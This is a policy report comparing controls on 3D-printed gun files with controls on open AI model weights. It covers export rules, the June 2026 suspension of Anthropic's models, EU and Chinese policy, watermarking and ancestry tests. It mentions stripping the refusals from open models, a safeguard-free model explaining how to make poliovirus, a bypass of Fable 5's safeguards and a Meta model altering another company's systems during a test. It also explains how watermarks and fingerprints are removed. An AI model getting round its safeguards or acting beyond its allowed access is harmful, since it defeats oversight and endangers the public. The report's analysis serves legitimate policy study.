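| Publication | Federal export rules; New Jersey's ban on distribution | Does not reach existing copies or publishers nobody can identify |
| Hosting | A website removes gun files when it finds them | Publishers move to hosts that allow them |
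| Possession | New South Wales's ban on holding gun blueprints | Police must search a device to find the file |
| Printers and materials | Software that refuses to print gun parts | The same machines and plastic have many lawful uses |
| Making and owning the gun | New Jersey's ban on unlicensed printing | Police usually learn of the gun late |

Laws on possessing these files differ widely. In 2015 the Australian state of New South Wales made it a crime to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and people such as licensed gunmakers are exempt. Canada has punished possession since December 2023, but only if the person has the file in order to make or traffic guns. New Jersey's 2018 law punishes distributing the file and printing the gun but does not mention possessing the file. British prosecutors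 have used a terrorism law on information useful to an attacker to charge extremists who kept gun-making instructions.

A simple possession offence helps police who find the files and a printer but no finished gun. It also catches people who are merely curious. Canada's version avoids this, but prosecutors must prove what the owner intended. New Jersey does not criminalise private possession of the files, which limits the intrusion but means police cannot charge anyone until somebody shares a file or starts printing.

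Comparing the number of printed guns in each place would be a misleading way to judge these laws. People have most reason to print a gun where they cannot easily buy one, and governments that restrict ordinary guns are also the most likely to ban the files. New South Wales could therefore find more printed guns per gun owner than a permissive American state even if its blueprint law worked well.

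Controls on hosting gun files depend on the cooperation of the sites that host them. In 2025 Thingiverse, a large library of printable designs, agreed to detect gun files automatically, at the request of Manhattan's district attorney. This probably keeps hobbyists from coming across files for gun parts while looking for something else. But the Gatalog publishes its files on Odysee, a video and file-sharing site, where anyone can get them for free, according to AmmoLand.

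Legislators in California, New York and Washington State considered bills in 2026 to require 3D printers to have software that blocks the printing of gun parts. Photocopiers block copies of many banknotes by detecting a fixed pattern on the notes. Gun parts have no such pattern, so the software would have to identify them by shape. Because some gun parts look much like brackets or tool handles, it would block some harmless jobs and miss some gun parts. It would also have no effect on printers people already own unless the owners installed it.

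Materials are an even less precise target. In October 2026, San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers, over its marketing ties to printed guns, according to *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights website. If the suit succeeds, the company might change how it advertises, but people who print guns could still buy the same plastic as everyone else.

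The technical experts who met at the UN in June 2026 discussed most of these options. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript, some states had made it a crime to distribute, download or possess gun files online, or to print guns illegally. Proposals included blocking software, training for customs officers and police, and approaches to printing companies, delivery firms and social media platforms, which could flag risks and remove files. The summary does not name the states, indicate that they agreed, or report whether any of the new offences had reduced the number of printed guns.

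Some states warned against drawing resources away from efforts to stop the diversion of conventional weapons, and asked for protection for licensed activities. The concern about resources is sound for many of them. Armed groups in the Sahel take factory-made rifles from army depots, so a police force there would gain little from searching for files. Searching would be more useful in a country with few guns in circulation, where a printed pistol may be the easiest gun for a criminal to get. A single global recommendation would not suit both places.

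### Counting printed guns

American police recover far more home-made guns than they used to. The federal firearms bureau received trace requests for 1,629 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. It does not say how many were printed, and most of them probably came from kits of unfinished parts. Even with kit guns included, home-made guns were only about 2 per cent of the roughly 1.9 million guns the bureau tried to trace from 2017 to 2021.

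Narrower counts also rose steeply. Everytown collected figures from about 20 American cities, where police recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect police learning to recognise printed guns. An officer who had never seen a printed frame in 2020 could easily have recorded the gun as an ordinary one without a serial number.

The larger problem is deciding what counts as a printed gun. Most of the guns that police call printed have a printed frame or receiver and factory-made metal parts, and few are all plastic like the Liberator. After the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare was shot dead in Manhattan in December 2024, police arrested a suspect carrying a pistol with a printed frame and a metal slide and barrel. One police force might list such a weapon as printed, another as home-made and a third under the name of the factory design it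 copies.

Printed accessories make the numbers even harder to interpret. A small conversion device can make an ordinary pistol fire automatically, and people print these devices or import metal ones. The federal firearms bureau recovered 814 conversion devices between 2012 and 2016 and 5,454 in the following five years. Police who seize a factory pistol with a printed device will probably count it as a factory pistol, even though the printed part made it a machine gun. The UN experts treated conversion devices as part of the same problem as printed guns, which seems right for policy but makes the totals harder to compare.

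In June 2023, Canadian police forces carried out a coordinated operation against 3D-printed guns and seized about 440 firearms, of which roughly 50 were printed. People who print guns evidently often have conventional ones too, so an investigation that starts with a printer can uncover a large number of those as well.

Attackers have also used printed guns to kill. In October 2019 a far-right gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with several home-made weapons, some of which had printed parts. He failed to break through the synagogue's door, then murdered two people nearby. He had wanted to show that improvised weapons worked, but his guns jammed repeatedly. Designs have improved since, so Halle is a poor guide to what an attacker could do now.

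Resistance fighters in Myanmar printed guns after the 2021 coup, when they had very few others. Many later switched to captured or factory-made rifles. This is probably the clearest case of printed guns helping an armed group, and it suggests that they mainly helped the group get through its first months. A count of the group's weapons after several years of war would not show this.

### Did removing the files make them harder to get?

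The 2013 order did not end access to the Liberator. Three years later, Davis noted that all the files Defense Distributed had removed were still available on sites such as The Pirate Bay. The law-review essay *The Right to Share Arms?* argues from this that restricting the files was futile, which is correct for the original files. It mocks the court for protecting national security from files that were already online and would stay there.

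This argument is less convincing for files that did not yet exist. Defense Distributed posted nothing new while it waited for federal approval, although it had further designs ready, including some for its own milling machine. The order held back this one publisher for several years because Defense Distributed had a name, an address and a business to lose. From about 2019, loose groups of hobbyists, many of them anonymous, took over much of the design work and produced guns far more practical than the Liberator. It is impossible to say whether they would have started sooner if the field had been open, or whether publicity from the court fight drew them in.

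Controls have also made the files somewhat less convenient to obtain. When Defense Distributed sent them by post in 2018, customers had to place an order and give an address. According to Krause, the company has screened visitors since it resumed online publication in 2020, excluding people outside the United States and New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. But only sites that choose to obey the law screen New Jersey residents, who can still find The Gatalog's files with an online search.

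Supporters of removal can answer that most people are not determined, and that small obstacles stop many of them. This is often true of impulsive acts but less so of printing guns, which already takes patience and practice. Someone willing to spend days printing and assembling a gun will probably spend another hour looking for the file. Removal matters more for teenagers and beginners, who may give up or ask for help in a forum that police are watching.

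The surest effect of the laws is to give courts grounds to act. New Jersey can prosecute a distributor before anyone fires the gun, and police in New South Wales can charge a person who has the blueprint and no weapon. California used a civil suit to pursue publishers who live in Florida. The number of prosecutions does not show whether such cases reduce the number of printed guns, since a state could convict many people while the files spread as before. Data on which designs police find would help. If printed guns found in New Jersey came increasingly from old files while those found in neighbouring states came from new ones, that would suggest that the ban on distribution had slowed the spread of new designs.

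Marking and tracing offer little help with 3D-printed guns. SEESAC's summary of the UN secretary-general's latest report on small arms lists 3D printing among the technologies that complicate both, and a gun made at home may have no factory record. Police can still look for the parts and supplies that people seldom make themselves. A printed gun usually needs a metal barrel and nearly always needs factory-made cartridges, so a country that controls the sale of both can partly limit what people who already have the file can do with it.

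## Open model weights and attempts to control them, 2025 to 2026

Model weights spread online as gun files do, but a leading model costs far more to make than a plastic pistol and can do far more. Since January 2025 the United States has tried several times to control advanced models, but its measures applied mainly to models whose developers kept the weights private. The best open models came from China and remained free to download.

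### How far behind are the open models?

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Meta and the start-up Reflection AI offer open models in the United States, and Mistral does in France.

Open models are free to download, and some are small enough to run on a personal device. The most capable can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). A criminal or armed group that cannot afford the hardware can rent computing power, but it then depends on a company that may keep records of its customers.

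*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. Researchers gave both kinds of model the same tests, matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest required ten or more years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. The researchers also used simulated computer networks, including one called "The Last Ones", in which the attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

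| Open model | Closed model it equalled on short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" | Cost of one full-length network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | about $1.19 |

AISI concluded from these results that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap has also narrowed on broader measures. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap at four to eight months.

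The upper figure of seven months fits GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek's model, which lagged further behind on the network attack. It did worse there than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the alarms and human defenders of a well-protected company. But its researchers probably underestimated the open models slightly, because they made no special effort to get the best out of them.

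A model's price may matter to attackers as much as its ability. A full-length network run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model. For the same money, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times, though it would get less far each time.

The estimate is also a weak guide to the next open models. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match them between August and November, but AISI did not predict that they would. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release openly at the end of July, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but, according to The Decoder, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability when the closed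 models have just improved sharply.

Open models are also less well protected, since anyone who has the weights can often remove the built-in refusals easily.

### Documented misuse and demonstrations

The clearest criminal use of open models is to make sexual images of children. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights are public, to produce such images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks this material, had warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline undetected.

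Hackers have used open models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software called LameHug that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write commands for the computers it had infected. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence unit. The software reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access even though the model was open. Criminals have also sold hacking chatbots since 2023, and the seller of an early one, WormGPT, reportedly built it on an open model.

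Some reported cases of misuse have turned out to be tests. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, a program that used an open model from OpenAI to write its attack code. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as an experiment and it had never been used against anyone.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes another demonstration, which concerned biological weapons. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit organisation, told an open Chinese model without its safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered. The demonstration does not show that a novice could have followed the answer, because making the virus also requires laboratory skill and materials.

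There is much less evidence about armed groups. Islamic State supporters circulated news broadcasts with AI-generated presenters in 2024, but both commercial services and open models can make such videos. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety.

Public cases probably understate the use of open models because nobody can monitor it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could discover this because the hackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, investigators would have had to infer its use from traces on the victims' computers.

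### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The Commerce Department issued its first export control on model weights on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that sending advanced models abroad, even to an ally, increased the risk that hostile states would steal or divert them. Companies would have had until 15 May to comply.

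The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Sending their weights to any country would have required a licence or an exception, and the department would normally have refused applications for countries outside a list of close partners. The department also claimed authority over qualifying weights trained abroad on certain American-controlled chips. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the department believed that no existing model had yet reached the threshold.

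Unlike ready-to-print gun files, published weights were exempt from export licensing, however large the model. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in India could have published them online without one. A foreign data centre storing controlled weights would have needed strict security, including a windowless server area and either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. But according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), none of the data-centre guidelines prevents "intentional publication of model weights".

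The exemption also freed a closed model from control if somebody had published a model that took more computing operations to train. Suppose a Chinese developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. American companies could then have exported any closed model below that level without a licence. They could also have fine-tuned the Chinese model with up to 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, a tenth of the original number, and exported the result without publishing it. This made some sense, since there is little point in restricting what a rival gives away, but it let a foreign developer loosen an American control by publishing a model.

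None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration said it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

The rule remained law for another eighteen months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the department had only told its staff not to enforce it. In one version of its press release, the department said it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirmed that the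 department had never enforced it. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether licensing closed weights works.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The government used export controls on closed models a year later. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the government required a licence for each foreign user, and that Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality in real time. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that evening.

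The letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic called the method narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

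Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right. The legal basis was also uncertain. Customers of a closed model use it without receiving its weights, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported. The January 2025 data-centre guidelines had expressly left such access unrestricted.

The shutdown lasted about two and a half weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 was initially available only to approved organisations in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic agreed to work with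 the government on ways to assess model security. DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The US government could stop the use of both models within hours, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights. The episode gave foreign customers of closed developers a reason to prefer open models.

### A federal review that leaves out open models

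By August 2026 the administration had set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review exempted open-weight models from American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy understood the exemption to cover Chinese open models too. Because the framework is secret, both accounts rest on what officials have revealed.

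Some officials had instead wanted to restrict Chinese open models. They accused the developers of training them on the outputs of American closed models, a technique called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to an industry campaign against such restrictions, which in his view went too far.

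MacCarthy gives Meta as an example of the inconsistency. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a faulty set-up and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. As MacCarthy understands the exemption, the decision to publish would take the newer model out of the review, though that model could cause the same kind of accident.

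Opponents of reviewing open models argue that testing their safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. This understates the difference, since the developer of a closed model can notice the attempt and block the customer. A better reason to review open models is that a review can measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and the last chance to act on the result is before publication.

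A review has little effect unless the government can stop a model that fails it. MacCarthy proposes banning such models and enforcing the ban through the companies that host weights or rent out computing power. Meanwhile, the federal government has been encouraging American open models, including through an Energy Department programme that Hedlin wants it to expand.

### The European Union's threshold

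The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers open and closed general-purpose models but imposes fewer requirements on some open ones. A developer that publishes the weights under a free licence, with information on the model's design and use, need not prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use from this exemption.

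The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not they publish the weights. The American measures impose no such duties on developers who publish their weights.

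Training compute is an imperfect guide to risk. It is commonly estimated as six operations per active weight for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 rivalled the best closed models of its time. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only after someone recognised that it was dangerous.

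A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the code focuses on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users because open models are hard to monitor after release. Mistral reportedly committed to the code, while Meta refused to sign it.

The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Its power to fine developers who refuse is due to begin in August 2026. Such an order could end the use of a closed model in Europe, but for an open model it could only stop the developer from distributing more copies. The threat of a fine may still influence developers with European customers before they publish a model, though it matters less to those with no business in Europe.

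### China's two policies

China's leading developers are the main source of capable open models. Their government could stop them from releasing these models, but it has officially encouraged openness since at least 2017. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness".

Webster warns against reading that line on its own. Xi next said that AI needs to be kept secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese rules on generative AI also give development and security equal weight. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and that they have not decided how much risk they would accept.

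The Chinese government has good reasons to allow open releases for now. Open models win Chinese companies users and investors, and they undercut expensive American services. They also suit developers that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. A growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems to him more likely to change it.

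On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

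The draft is compatible with Xi's support for openness, but it could let the government examine a model before its developer publishes it. If a new open release needs even a simplified licence, officials can refuse to grant one. Whether a release needs a licence depends largely on how the final text defines technology that is already public, since a developer might argue that posting the weights makes them public.

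China's draft would control the overseas deployment of restricted models, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order of June 2026 restricted that kind of access. So far, each government has been most willing to regulate the kind of model its own companies lead in, though China has not yet finalized its draft.

### Are weights protected speech?

A US law that required permission to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system regardless. The January 2025 rule did not raise this question because it exempted publication.

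Those who regard weights as speech can point out that weights are information, and that researchers publish them so that others can study, criticise and improve a model. American courts have treated some computer code as speech for similar reasons. Unlike code, which programmers can read, weights are billions of numbers produced by training that nobody can read. Most people download them to run them, as they would any other program.

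Under the test in the 2026 appeals ruling on gun files, a university that releases a small model with a paper explaining how it works has a stronger free speech claim than a company that releases a finished product. But a single release can both explain how a model works and supply a finished product. A decision about weights would also not settle whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

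The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot or DeepSeek probably could not bring a First Amendment challenge from China, but their American users might be able to. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, because the requirement burdened their right to receive it.

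If weights count as speech, a licence would be harder to defend than a penalty after publication, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop publication in advance. In another 1965 case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, prove their case and obtain a prompt court ruling. A licensing office for weights might have to do the same. The State Department's two-year delay over the gun files would fail that standard.

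The design of a law restricting open weights may matter as much as whether weights count as speech. Even if they do, a narrow restriction on a model that has shown dangerous abilities in tests could survive a court challenge. A ban on all open weights would be much harder to justify, though lawyers are discussing one. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

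### Chips instead of weights

The rule that formally repealed the weights control in November 2026 also limited access to computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Existing data centres that serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will also need a licence, because of the risk of diversion.

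These controls largely avoid the speech question, and they apply before a model exists. They could slow the release of open models, since the leading developers are Chinese and have relied on data centres abroad. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. But the rule restricts Chinese companies whether or not they publish their weights, and an American developer with plenty of chips can still publish its own. As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

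## Applying marking, tracing and stockpile rules to model weights

Marking, tracing, guarded depots and ammunition limits all have some counterpart for model weights. Since 2025, researchers have tested several ways of marking models.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest mark for a file is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file's entire contents. In practice, two files have the same hash only if they are identical, so a library such as Hugging Face can recognise an exact copy of a banned model at once. But changing a single weight changes the hash. Anyone who fine-tunes a model, or compresses it to fit a smaller computer, therefore removes the mark, even if they don't mean to.

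A digital signature adds the developer's identity. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models. Signatures protect users from tampered downloads, but they don't stop a user from hiding a model's origin, because the model runs just as well without its signature. A missing signature isn't suspicious the way a filed-off serial number on a rifle is, because most models were never signed.

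Every copy of a published model also has the same hash and signature. Like the maker's name on a rifle, and unlike its serial number, these marks cannot distinguish one person's copy from another's.

### Watermarks in what a model writes

A watermark marks the text that a model produces. In a common design, a secret key selects some words at each step, and the model generates those words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers do not notice, but someone with the key can measure the excess. Companies with closed models can apply the watermark as the model generates text. The user of an open model could switch that step off, so researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights.

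*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such watermarks survive the changes users commonly make. The researchers marked a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, altered it, and had it write 100 passages of roughly 150 words. The table gives the share of passages in which they could still detect each of two watermarks, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of unmarked text.

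| Change to the model | Watermark learned by training | Watermark added as noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 97% |
| Removal of half the weights | 100% | 97% |
| Equal blend with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

The watermark survives compression and pruning (the removal of weights) because both are meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning is meant to change that behaviour, and none of the five watermarks in the study survived full fine-tuning on web text. Fine-tuning on mathematics weakened the watermark less in ordinary prose but more in mathematical text.

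A year later, *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen et al., 2026) reported much the same weakness in a newer Llama model. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, fine-tuning cut detection from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40 per cent on other subjects.

Scharff and colleagues made progress on keeping watermarks detectable after merging, in which users blend the weights of several models to combine their skills. People have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. During training, the researchers repeatedly blended the watermarked model with its unmarked original so that the watermark would survive merging. For one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average.

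The strongest recent result is *OpenStamp*, by Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026). They watermarked a model by changing only its last layer, which turns its internal calculations into words. After they fine-tuned a marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, they could still detect the watermark in every news-style passage, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. In answers to instructions, which is how most people use these models, detection fell to 70 per cent. Detection rates for three other watermarks on the same answers were 9, 30 and 71 per cent. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the watermark with the 71 per cent rate, called Unremovable, sits in an extra component that common models lack, so a user can disable it.

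A detection rate of 70 per cent may be enough for some purposes, such as identifying a propaganda campaign, because investigators need to recognise only a few of the many passages it publishes. Watermarks help much less when the model's output never becomes public, as when someone reads its advice on making a weapon. OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the unmarked original secret, since anyone who had both versions could subtract one from the other. It therefore cannot mark open models that people have already downloaded.

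### Tests of ancestry

Investigators can also look for similarities between models, even when the developer has not marked them. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, because large changes would cost nearly as much as training a new one. A statistical test can therefore compare two models and estimate whether one descends from the other.

Some tests need only the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave up to 3,000 random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parents and a set of unrelated models, and recorded the first word or part of a word in each answer. If the suspect agreed with one possible parent significantly more often than with any other model, they concluded that it descended from that parent.

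On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive findings were correct. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test began to detect slight similarities between models that had merely been trained on similar data. The results also depended on the unrelated models used for comparison. With only four, fewer than 10 per cent of the positive findings were correct on the more varied of the two test sets.

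Tests that compare the weights directly are more sensitive. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent.

A user who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat the simplest comparisons by reordering its internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that matches up the two models' units before comparing them. It recognised every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers, but it cannot give an exact probability of error. Pruning also defeats some methods. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a popular measure that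 directly compares weights detected almost no resemblance between Llama 2 and its pruned descendants.

These weight comparisons cannot detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers need not share any of its weights. American security agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

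### Searching two million models

A test for whether one model descends from another can work well on a few hundred models but fail when used to search a large library. Suppose a library holds 2 million models, close to the 1.86 million that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed on Hugging Face, and 500 of them descend from a banned model. Suppose also, using invented error rates, that the test catches 95 per cent of the true descendants and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 475 true descendants and 2,000 other models, so roughly four in five of the flagged models would not descend from the banned one.

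| Illustration only | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True descendants | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Other models | about 2,000 | about 1,997,500 | 1,999,500 |

The test produces about 2,475 matches, of which only 19 per cent are correct. The false matches outnumber the true ones because there are 4,000 times as many other models as true descendants. For even half of the matches to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.024 per cent. Such a search would not achieve the high share of correct matches that Nikolić and colleagues reported, because true descendants made up most of the models in their study.

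Published experiments are too small to establish error rates this low. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, July 2026) presents a tool that samples a model's weights over the internet in about two minutes, without downloading the whole file. The tool identified the correct parent of all 13 scored models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. That is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.8 per cent, which would produce roughly 55,000 false matches in a library of 2 million models.

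Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is merely suggestive. A host could follow the same principle by using the first test only to choose models for closer examination. If a second test had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 451 true matches and two false ones. In practice, both tests might falsely match two models that learned from the same data. But a library's staff could examine a few thousand models before removing any. A filter that automatically deleted every match would mostly delete false matches.

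### What is left to trace?

Investigators trace a rifle to find the point where it was diverted to the illegal market, but a model that its developer deliberately published has no such point. An ancestry test might show that a criminal's model descends from Alibaba's Qwen, but anyone with an internet connection could lawfully have downloaded Qwen and altered it. The trace would stop at Alibaba, whereas a rifle's sales records can lead past the manufacturer to a dealer, an army or a poorly run depot.

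Tracing is more useful when the developer did not intend to publish the weights. In January 2024, a model called Miqu-70B appeared online without explanation. The chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Miqu descended from Meta's Llama 2. Their test could show the model's ancestry but not who leaked it.

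To identify a leaker, a developer can give each recipient a copy with a different mark, which would make the mark a true serial number. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a mark that stores an owner's code in how a model answers certain questions. The code remained almost entirely readable after instruction fine-tuning and after compression to 4 bits.

No one tried to destroy the mark in that test, and other marks have failed against deliberate attacks. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports an attack that succeeded every time against one well-known scheme. Two recipients could also compare their copies to find where the marks differ. Marking individual copies is therefore more likely to identify a careless recipient than a spy who tries to remove the mark.

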